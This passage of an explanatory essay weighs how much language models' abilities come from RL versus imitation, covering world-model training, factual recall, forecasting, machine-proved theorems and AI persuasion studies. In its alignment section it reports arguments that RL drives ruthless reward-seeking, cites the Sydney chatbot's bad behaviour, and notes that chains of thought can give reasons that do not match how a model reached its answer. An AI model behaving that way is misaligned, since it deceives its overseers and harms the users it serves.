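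When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they fine-tuned first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could do little more than make those solutions more likely. On six tests unrelated to maths, fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, and RL left them almost unchanged.

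This can't be the whole explanation, because the maths models in Yue and colleagues' tests had also gone straight from pretraining to RL, and they still solved fewer problems than their base models at large $k$. One possible reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while the crossovers described earlier often appeared only with more. Another is that the Qwen2.5 models had seen far more text in pretraining, including a lot of maths, so their pretraining may have done what fine-tuning did for the small model. If so, RL adds most when a model has learned little beforehand, and mainly improves the reliability of models that have already learned a lot.

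The early results also have limits. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the published averages exclude them. On competition-level problems, direct RL did worse than fine-tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining. This helped RL more than making the model four times larger did. When they fine-tuned on about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem. Imitation can evidently also widen the range of problems a model can solve, if varied solutions are available.

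Almost all of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and many used short RL runs. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Zhang and colleagues for 460, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, because those companies don't release their base models.

A LessWrong author roughly checked this using METR's estimates of the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. From GPT-4 to o1, this length grew 7.8-fold when models had one attempt per task and 6.3-fold when they had eight and needed only one success. The author estimated that if o1 had only become more reliable at tasks GPT-4 occasionally completed, the gain with eight attempts would have been barely half the gain with one. This suggests that something besides reliability improved, but it doesn't show that RL was responsible,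 because o1 may also have had a better base model.

### Passing on what RL found

DeepSeek-AI compared RL with imitation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Another copy of the base model, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-AI's much larger reasoning model, R1, scored 72.6% without any RL of its own.

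Imitation clearly won, but the imitated model, R1, had learned its reasoning largely through RL. R1 also started from a far larger base model, so the comparison shows that copying a strong model works better than having a weak one discover everything itself. It doesn't show how much of R1's skill came from its size and how much from RL. Yue and colleagues similarly argue that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it didn't have, whereas the RL they tested could not. Imitation can pass on skills found through RL, as it passed on Stockfish's judgement to the chess network that played without search, but those skills must first be discovered some other way.

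This makes it harder to divide the credit between the two methods. If one company trains a model by RL, and another fine-tunes its own model on the resulting chains of thought, the second company has used only imitation. Byrnes would still count this as RL, because the ability came from RL. A commenter on his article described a common recipe in which developers use RL to produce successful rollouts in several fields, then train one model to imitate them. Here, the share of compute that goes to each kind of training is weak evidence of which kind first produced the useful behaviour.

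### Byrnes's case for imitation

In July 2026, Byrnes argued that frontier language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. He accepts that RL matters, but thinks imitation matters far more. He relies partly on the studies by Yue, Karan and Venhoff and their colleagues, though he warns against trusting old results on open models too much.

Pretraining also accounts for nearly all of the "bits of selection" he counts, one for each doubling of the probability of success. This holds even for the 20-step task, where RL improves the chance of success enormously, because, as Byrnes points out, long answers are also far harder to produce by chance. Suppose the answer takes 1,000 tokens, and one token in a thousand would be acceptable at each position. Random typing then succeeds with a probability of $10^{-3000}$. Pretraining raises this to $10^{-20}$, a gain of about 9,900 bits,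 and RL raises it to 36%, a gain of about 65 bits.

The arithmetic is right, but the measure is heavily weighted towards whichever stage of training comes first. Most of those 9,900 bits go to writing grammatical text on the right subject. An early model like GPT-2 would probably have gained most of them and still been useless for the task. The count shows how much RL depends on pretraining, but not that the last 65 bits contain little of what people mean by ability.

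Byrnes's other main argument rests on the fact that these models' chains of thought are sometimes odd but mostly readable. Imitating human text naturally produces readable reasoning. RL usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward stops the reasoning from becoming unreadable to humans. Byrnes infers that if RL had transformed these models, their chains of thought would look like random tokens.

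Commenters gave several reasons why readable text could hide larger changes. Words can shift in meaning, and a model can leave out steps or give reasons that don't match how it reached its answer. Human language may also be an efficient way to reason about many subjects. One commenter noted that mathematicians and Go players often reach an insight through something they can't put into words, then write it down in familiar terms. Developers can also keep the text readable on purpose, as DeepSeek-AI did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language after R1-Zero had mixed several.

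Byrnes replied that a model whose reasoning stayed readable could have some new concepts but could not have been completely transformed. He compared a teenager starting number theory with the advanced mathematician she becomes. Her later notes, even the parts in ordinary words, would make no sense to her younger self, and he sees no such gap between models before and after RL. This more modest claim is convincing, and it still allows that RL made important changes, which was the commenters' point.

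They also argued that the importance of a new idea has little to do with its size. A mathematical discovery often consists of one small insight that rearranges familiar concepts, so a small change from RL could produce one. Byrnes accepts this for small advances. But he contrasts it with the two centuries in which mathematicians built number theory from scratch, and with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated chess and Go knowledge within days. He thinks RL on language models does nothing comparable, and only slightly adjusts what the models have already learned from people. Another commenter objected that Go has properties few other fields share, so AlphaZero is a poor guide to the speed of progress elsewhere. Byrnes thinks this strengthens his claim, because language models get their large body of connected knowledge from pretraining rather than RL.

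From this he infers that the models should do best where people have left plenty of examples and a program can check the results, as in debugging software. He considers it an open question whether checkable rewards alone could lead a model to master a subject far from anything people have thought about, and says he has seen no demonstration of it.

### What follows for alignment

Byrnes thinks the source of a model's abilities also affects its goals. RL reinforces whatever raises the reward, so in his view a system that got its abilities entirely from RL would pursue its reward ruthlessly. He expects one that got them from imitation to behave more like the people in its training data, though not necessarily safely. His example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he says had no RL and which behaved very badly, but in a recognisably human way. He thinks current models are mostly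 imitators, which would explain why they are only sometimes ruthless, and he expects more RL to make them less human-like.

The argument is weakest where it moves from abilities to goals. As one commenter noted, a model's goals, like its general habits of reasoning, may take up very little information. RL could then change them almost completely while contributing only a small share of what the model knows. The training text also describes sociopaths and invented aliens, so a model could draw on it and still behave in ways that few people would. Byrnes called this a reasonable position, and said he couldn't work out from first principles how quickly RL would wear away what imitation had provided. But if RL has contributed as little as he thinks and has already caused obvious misbehaviour, he takes that as a bad sign for models that will get much more RL.

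## What RL fine-tuning does to a model's picture of the world

RL can make a model much more likely to succeed at a task without making it any better at predicting what will happen. There are two separate arguments that RL can hardly improve a world model. The first is that rewards carry little information, and noisy updates make that information inefficient to use. The second is that standard RL doesn't train a model to predict its surroundings, though developers can change this by changing which tokens count towards the loss.

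### What the loss leaves out

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that adds up shopping baskets. It runs the tests, and the terminal returns an error because the program looks for an entry called "price" that doesn't exist. The agent opens the data file and finds that the entry is called "cost". It edits the program, runs the tests again, and they pass. In all, the agent writes 300 tokens and the terminal returns 1,200.

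The model read all 1,500 tokens, but RL trains it only on the 300 it wrote. Leaving out GRPO's limits on how far each update can go, the loss for one rollout is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\,A\,\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $A$ is the rollout's advantage, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for tokens the terminal returned. Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, describes this masking as common practice. If the model had given the error message a probability of one in a thousand, pretraining on the same transcript would have penalised it by about 10 bits and made such an error less surprising next time. RL makes no such correction.

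The mask excludes the terminal's output because the model didn't generate that text. If the training program applied the advantage to every token, it would make "all tests passed" more likely and error messages less likely, because the first appears mostly in successful rollouts and the second mostly in failed ones. The model would learn to predict success regardless of what it did.

But the mask also discards evidence about how the environment works. Even a group of failed rollouts, which gives GRPO no training signal, shows what the files contain and how the program responds. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter agent often solved its task in fewer than 15% of rollouts, so most of the agent's observations produced little learning.

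RL could still improve a model's predictions indirectly, since choosing a good command may require some idea of what the command will do. Researchers can measure whether this happens.

### Predictions before and after RL

Shrivastava and colleagues trained agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. On 100 tasks held back from training, GRPO raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 34.2% to 54.9%. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 transcripts written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, across three sets of tasks. GRPO had barely changed the prediction loss on any of the three sets.

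Standard RL made the agent much better at its work but left it with much to learn about predicting the terminal's output. When the researchers also trained the model to predict that output, its loss on the held-back tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%.

The test can miss some of what an agent has learned, because it averages over the exact wording of every output. An agent might have learned that a certain command will fail without learning to predict the text of the error message. If only a few tokens in each transcript depended on that knowledge, the average would barely change.

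*True Agents Model the World* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, found something similar with ordinary text. RL barely changed how well a 4-billion-parameter model predicted 200 short extracts from Wikipedia. Training the model to predict the results of its tool calls improved these predictions considerably, most of all when the tool was web search. The model may not have learned many new facts, though, because other environments also helped, including the word game Wordle, which can't have taught it much about the subjects of the articles. Prime Intellect suggests that the training brought back predictive abilities from pretraining that later fine-tuning had suppressed.

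### Recalling facts

RL can make a model better at recalling facts, even when it isn't allowed to reason first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved from 35% to 50%.

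The researchers had removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers from the rewards. The facts they later got right must already have been in the parameters, and RL made them easier to retrieve.

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models before RL. They then looked at the questions that a model had initially got wrong. RL fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that RL had made more likely.

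RL did more than reinforce the answers the models already gave most often. A majority vote among 32 answers from the original models gave only marginal gains, so the correct answer was often less common than a wrong one. RL made the correct answer more common than the wrong one, even for facts not in the training questions. The models probably had some internal sign of which answers were reliable and learned to use it better.

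The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions whose correct answers never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Some of these answers still appeared occasionally during training, and RL could then reinforce them.

On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the models scored around 4% to 5% before RL and no better afterwards, apart from a change of less than a percentage point for OLMo. RL helps little when a model almost never produces the right answer, because there are then almost no correct answers to reward.

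*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models can beat their instruction-tuned counterparts by 13 percentage points on PopQA, a test of facts about people and things, and by 24 points on a test of medical concepts. It attributes the gains to the models being better at finding facts they already had. But RL on maths and programming doesn't seem to develop this skill fully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that just telling models trained this way to think step by step improved their recall by 0.8% on average.

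A fact that a model can't retrieve is of little use for prediction. By making facts easier to retrieve, RL can improve the picture of the world a model works with, without adding any facts to it. How much RL can improve the picture this way depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### What changes inside the network

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' parameters before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated the RL training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

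Rounding accounts for many of the parameters that appear unchanged after RL, so their number doesn't show that RL affects only a small part of what a model knows. Training programs usually store parameters in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that it can store is about 1.0078, so a change of 0.003 to a parameter of exactly 1 is rounded away. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, which hides real changes to very small parameters.

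Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test and found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after RL. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which made the changes large enough to survive rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained with a more precise number format and got equally good models with no sparsity. RL evidently makes many changes that are too small for the usual number format to record.

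The number of changed parameters is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 14% of R1-Zero's parameters changed, about 94 billion of 671 billion, although its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information.

Zhu and colleagues also examined which parameters each method changes. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by matrices of parameters, and the input patterns that a matrix amplifies most are its principal directions. Supervised fine-tuning altered the parameters most closely tied to these directions, while RL mostly changed other parameters. Restricting RL to the parameters tied to the principal directions gave the worst results of the options tested, while restricting it to parameters with small values outside that group worked almost as well as training all of them.

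If facts were stored mainly in the principal directions, this would explain how RL leaves knowledge intact, but the experiments didn't test where facts are stored. RL runs on the same starting model tend to change the same parameters, even with different data. This overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated a network's internal coordinates in a way that left its outputs unchanged. The location of RL's changes is therefore limited evidence about their effect, because it depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the network and not just on what the network computes.

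Testing a model's behaviour gives more evidence of what it knows. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and programming. With RL, the model improved at its new task while its benchmark scores stayed nearly the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

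The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, it explained 71%.

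A simple case shows why RL moves less. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 40%, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers 50%. An ideal RL procedure removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, which gives 80% and 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second answer pushes that answer to 100%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is

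$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. This comes to 1 bit for RL and 3.3 bits for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients with a pass-or-fail reward reach the successful policy closest to the starting one. In this example the distance is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the original pass rate. That is the same count as one bit for each doubling of the chance of success.

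Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original helps preserve the original's mistakes as well as its knowledge. If a model has a false belief that doesn't affect the reward, RL is likely to leave it unchanged.

### Training agents to predict

The most direct remedy is to put the masked tokens back into training with a loss of their own. ECHO, the method that Shrivastava and colleagues propose, minimises

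$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $O$ is the set of tokens the environment returned, and $O'$ is the subset used for training, which excludes standard warnings about badly formatted commands. The second term is the pretraining loss applied to the terminal's output. Unlike pretraining text, this output shows the results of the model's own actions, including those in failed rollouts. The method needs no extra rollouts, and the model already calculates the necessary probabilities during the normal update.

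The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.05. At 0.2, training could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

Much of what an environment returns is also impossible to predict, such as product codes or random file names. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) therefore introduces PaW, a method that replaces the usual loss of $-\log p$ on each token with $1-p$. If a token has a probability of 0.001, the usual loss pushes the model toward it about 1,000 times as hard as the new loss does. PaW also ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and trains only on the results of actions the model was relatively uncertain about. It reduces the weight on prediction as the agent's rewards approach the maximum.

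With the new loss, PaW learns slowly from anything the model gives a very low probability, whether it is a random code or an important surprise. PaW is therefore better suited to strengthening expectations that a model already partly holds than to correcting ones that are badly wrong.

A third method trains prediction with RL itself. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) calls this method RWML. The model sees a situation and an action, reasons about them, and writes what it expects to happen. A separate model converts the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise, so the prediction needn't match the result's exact wording. Ordinary RL on the task follows.

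Each reward in RWML still carries at most one bit of information. But the model can receive one for every action instead of one for every rollout, so a 30-step rollout can supply up to 30 bits. Each reward also concerns a single prediction, which makes it easier to assign credit.

The researchers tested these methods on several kinds of task. TerminalBench-2.0 consists of difficult jobs in a computer terminal. ALFWorld describes household chores in text, WebShop simulates an online shop, and τ²-bench has the agent act as a customer service worker.

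| Method | Test | Starting model | RL alone | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0 | Qwen3-8B | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0 | Qwen3-14B | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0 | 8B model fine-tuned on expert examples | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| PaW | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| PaW | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| PaW | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% | 70.5% |
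| RWML | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| RWML | τ²-bench | Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 43.7% |

Prediction helped in every row, but the doubling on TerminalBench-2.0 is less impressive because it started from so few successes. Out of 445 attempts per model, successes rose from 12 to 23 for one model and from 23 to 48 for another, but only from 34 to 35 for the model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert examples. PaW's gains were also small where RL was already doing well. With a stronger RL algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld rose only from 90.8% to 91.8%.

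These results could have come from extra training or better formatting rather than from better predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* checks for this on ALFWorld. Learning to predict raised the success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% before any RL on the task itself, while training on the same data with rewards only for correct formatting raised it to 15.1%. On τ²-bench, learning to predict also reduced the share of invalid tool calls from 24.9% to 8.8%.

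How a model learns to predict also matters. After supervised fine-tuning on the same ALFWorld data, the model completed only 2.8% of tasks, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 10 points. With RWML, that score fell by 2.4 points. So RL can train a world model, and here it did less damage than ordinary next-token training. But RWML was sensitive to data quality. Success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9% when the researchers didn't filter out most of the easy examples, many of which came from invalid actions.

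Better prediction can improve an agent even without a reward for success. Shrivastava and colleagues took an agent trained with ECHO, switched off the reward, and trained it for up to 100 more steps solely to predict the terminal's output. Its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on another set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. These figures are for the best point in each run, and the gains on unfamiliar tasks required discarding rollouts with invalid commands. But in Prime Intellect's early tests, training on prediction alone made agents worse at their tasks.

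Prime Intellect also tested ECHO on writing programs in Forth, a language that is rare in pretraining data. A small Qwen model earned similar rewards during training with and without prediction, but it did better with prediction on harder problems that it hadn't trained on. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, collapsed after about 50 steps when the weight on prediction was 0.05. With a weight of 0.005, it mostly beat ordinary RL for about 500 steps, or nearly ten passes through the problems, before its test scores dropped suddenly.

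The company suspects overfitting. This would be a natural result of a denser signal, which lets a model learn more from each transcript and also memorise more of it. In the web-search environment, where much of the output consists of facts to memorise, test scores fell sharply after about one pass through the data.

Other researchers are trying variations on the same idea. *EnvRL* (2026), for example, also trains agents to work out which action led from one situation to the next. All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models in artificial environments, and the models mostly learned how a particular environment responds. The results are evidence that training by trial and error can improve a world model, but they don't show that an agent could acquire broad new knowledge this way.

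### What broad competence requires

There is also a theoretical argument that RL must produce a world model if it makes an agent competent enough. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an observer can work out how a sufficiently competent agent's environment behaves from how the agent pursues different goals, even if the agent was never trained on prediction.

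In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must pull it ten times, and can commit either to the door opening more than $k$ times or to its opening at most $k$ times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. When $k$ is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 65%, so the agent chooses it. When $k$ is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of only 38%, so the agent switches to "at most 7". An observer can infer from where the switch happens that the door opens roughly 70% of the time. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

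In general, suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The observer can then recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. Agents that only pursue one-step goals needn't have learned any such model.

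The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, and that the agent can see which situation it is in and get from any situation to any other. More importantly, it assumes that the agent is competent at every goal of the given length, including unusual ones involving levers. A model that has had RL on maths and programming falls far short of this, so the theorem is compatible with the finding that GRPO improved terminal agents without improving their predictions.

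The theorem shows what a competent agent must have learned. It also doesn't establish how much training it would take to produce such an agent, so it doesn't show that RL is a practical way to do so.

An agent with narrower goals gets no reward for keeping knowledge that is irrelevant to them. A programming agent, for example, gets the same reward whether or not it knows the capital of Mongolia. On average, the reward neither strengthens nor weakens that knowledge, so it survives only as long as the updates don't happen to damage it. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that the damage is usually small, at least in short training runs on small models. But the longer a company trains on a narrow set of tasks, the less it can count on the damage staying small.

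By these arguments, how much an agent needs to know about the world depends heavily on the range of tasks that developers reward. It will need to know a great deal to do well at a very wide variety of long tasks, but it can do well at a few kinds of task with a patchy picture.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, predicting the world is the task, so RL's effect on actions and its effect on predictions can't come apart so easily. A model reads about a future event, reasons about it and states a probability $q$. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, the training program can score the forecast with the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

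$$\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2]=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when the model states exactly $p$. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25.

This reward comes from real events rather than human judgment, so it does not limit the model to human level. But it provides even less information than the reward for a maths problem. Each of 16 attempts at a maths problem can provide new information, whereas 16 forecasts of one event all depend on the same outcome, which carries at most one bit. The outcome is also noisy, because an event with a 70% chance of happening does not happen 30% of the time.

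Turtel and colleagues tried this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, roughly 10,000 of them from the prediction market Polymarket and the rest synthetic. By combining seven forecasts per question, the model reached a Brier score of 0.193, about as good as that of OpenAI's much larger o1. It was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. In simulated betting on the market, it made a profit of $127, while o1 made $92.

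The outcomes of 110,000 questions would fit in a file of about 14 kilobytes, so the model can't have learned much about individual subjects from them. It could still have become better calibrated. Suppose a model says 90% for many events that happen only 70% of the time. It can improve its expected score from 0.25 to 0.21 by saying 70% instead, without learning anything about any particular event. To show that RL had improved the model's picture of the world, we would also need to see it get better at telling events that will happen from events that won't.

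AI forecasters have done increasingly well against people. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to the public, and an AI system has since won one of these cups. These results show that AI systems can compete with good human forecasters, but not how much RL contributed, because a system may also search for news, combine several models and update its forecasts more often than people do. To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would have to give the same model the same information before and after RL training, and compare its forecasts of events that hadn't yet happened when training ended.

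## What frontier systems above human level show

By late 2026, language models had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades and changed people's political opinions more effectively than champion debaters. Developers use RL on all their leading models, so systems trained with RL can clearly pass human level at some tasks. It is harder to tell whether RL was necessary, because the same systems also had extensive pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the ones that did mathematics reasoned for hours before answering.

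### From contest problems to open questions

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. The model scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI ran the test itself under contest conditions, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or outside help, and former IMO medallists graded the proofs. The score was enough for a gold medal and far above what the typical author of the model's training data would get. But five students got full marks that year, so the model did not beat the best individuals.

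Alexander Wei, one of the developers, attributed the model's performance to general-purpose RL and more computation at answer time. Another team member, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said the model thought for hours, where o1 had thought for seconds.

Open research problems are a stronger test, if they really are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. This was useful, but it pooled knowledge that people already had.

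The first well-checked result came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with about $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number, and so went beyond what people had achieved together on this one question. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper.

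Larger batches followed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal version of its Astra model on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, each took less than $2,000 of computation, but that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without success. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model, in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI said this time that it had posed about 4,000 problems, and it published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover a little over 9% of the problems posed. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics (Axios,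 *AI is changing math*, 2026).

### How far people have checked the proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia says the group advised on the release without endorsing the findings.

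The best protection against errors is Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of those without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

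Lean confirms only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean code and found they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

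A proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has been checked more carefully. OpenAI announced in October that a model had shown the theory to be mathematically sound. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, stated the right problem. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members do not claim to understand fully.

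Other claims are not yet as well verified. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that a November result on how fast a computer can multiply matrices has only a partial machine-checked proof. So nobody yet knows how many of OpenAI's theorems will turn out to be correct. But the unit-distance result and the Yang–Mills proof are enough to show that language models can sometimes go beyond all existing human mathematics, even if many of the others fail.

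### Out-arguing champion debaters

Persuasion is a different kind of test, because no program can check how an argument affects a listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI systems were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told these models to persuade by providing information, but did not train them for the task.

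AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than randomly recruited people, 5.6 further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 further than professional fundraisers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. In a test with real money, people who talked to Claude gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who talked to fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the same charity.

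By these figures, AI was more persuasive than the best individuals in the study, at least in text. But among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The advantage came largely from speed. The AI wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

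Even the slowed-down AI matched some of the world's best debaters, though nobody had trained it specifically to debate British policy. Its skill probably comes mainly from pretraining, which gave it a large store of facts and arguments on almost any subject. RL may also have helped, because developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and people may rate answers more highly for being convincing. One of the models, ChatGPT-4o, first came out before OpenAI's reasoning models, but comparing it with later ones wouldn't isolate the effect of RL, because their pretraining also differed.

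### Dividing the credit

The effects of different kinds of training can also depend on one another, which makes it hard to say what each contributed, even with full access to the models. In an invented example, a model solves 10% of a set of problems when its answers are short. Long reasoning alone raises this to 12%, RL alone to 20%, and the two together to 80%. RL therefore adds 10 points if the answers stay short and 68 if they are long. Both figures are correct, but neither is RL's share of the result. Real models probably show some of this effect, since RL teaches them to make good use of long reasoning.

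A developer could measure these effects by testing the same base model with and without RL, each with short and long reasoning. Partial comparisons exist for open models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly on the AIME during RL, but its answers also became much longer, and the AIME is a school contest. Outsiders have no such comparison for the systems that have proved new theorems. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the October manuscripts or released its prompts.

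In principle, a checker could replace some of the RL. Suppose a model without RL would find a certain proof once in 10,000 attempts. With 20,000 attempts and Lean to recognise success, it would find the proof with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.86.$$

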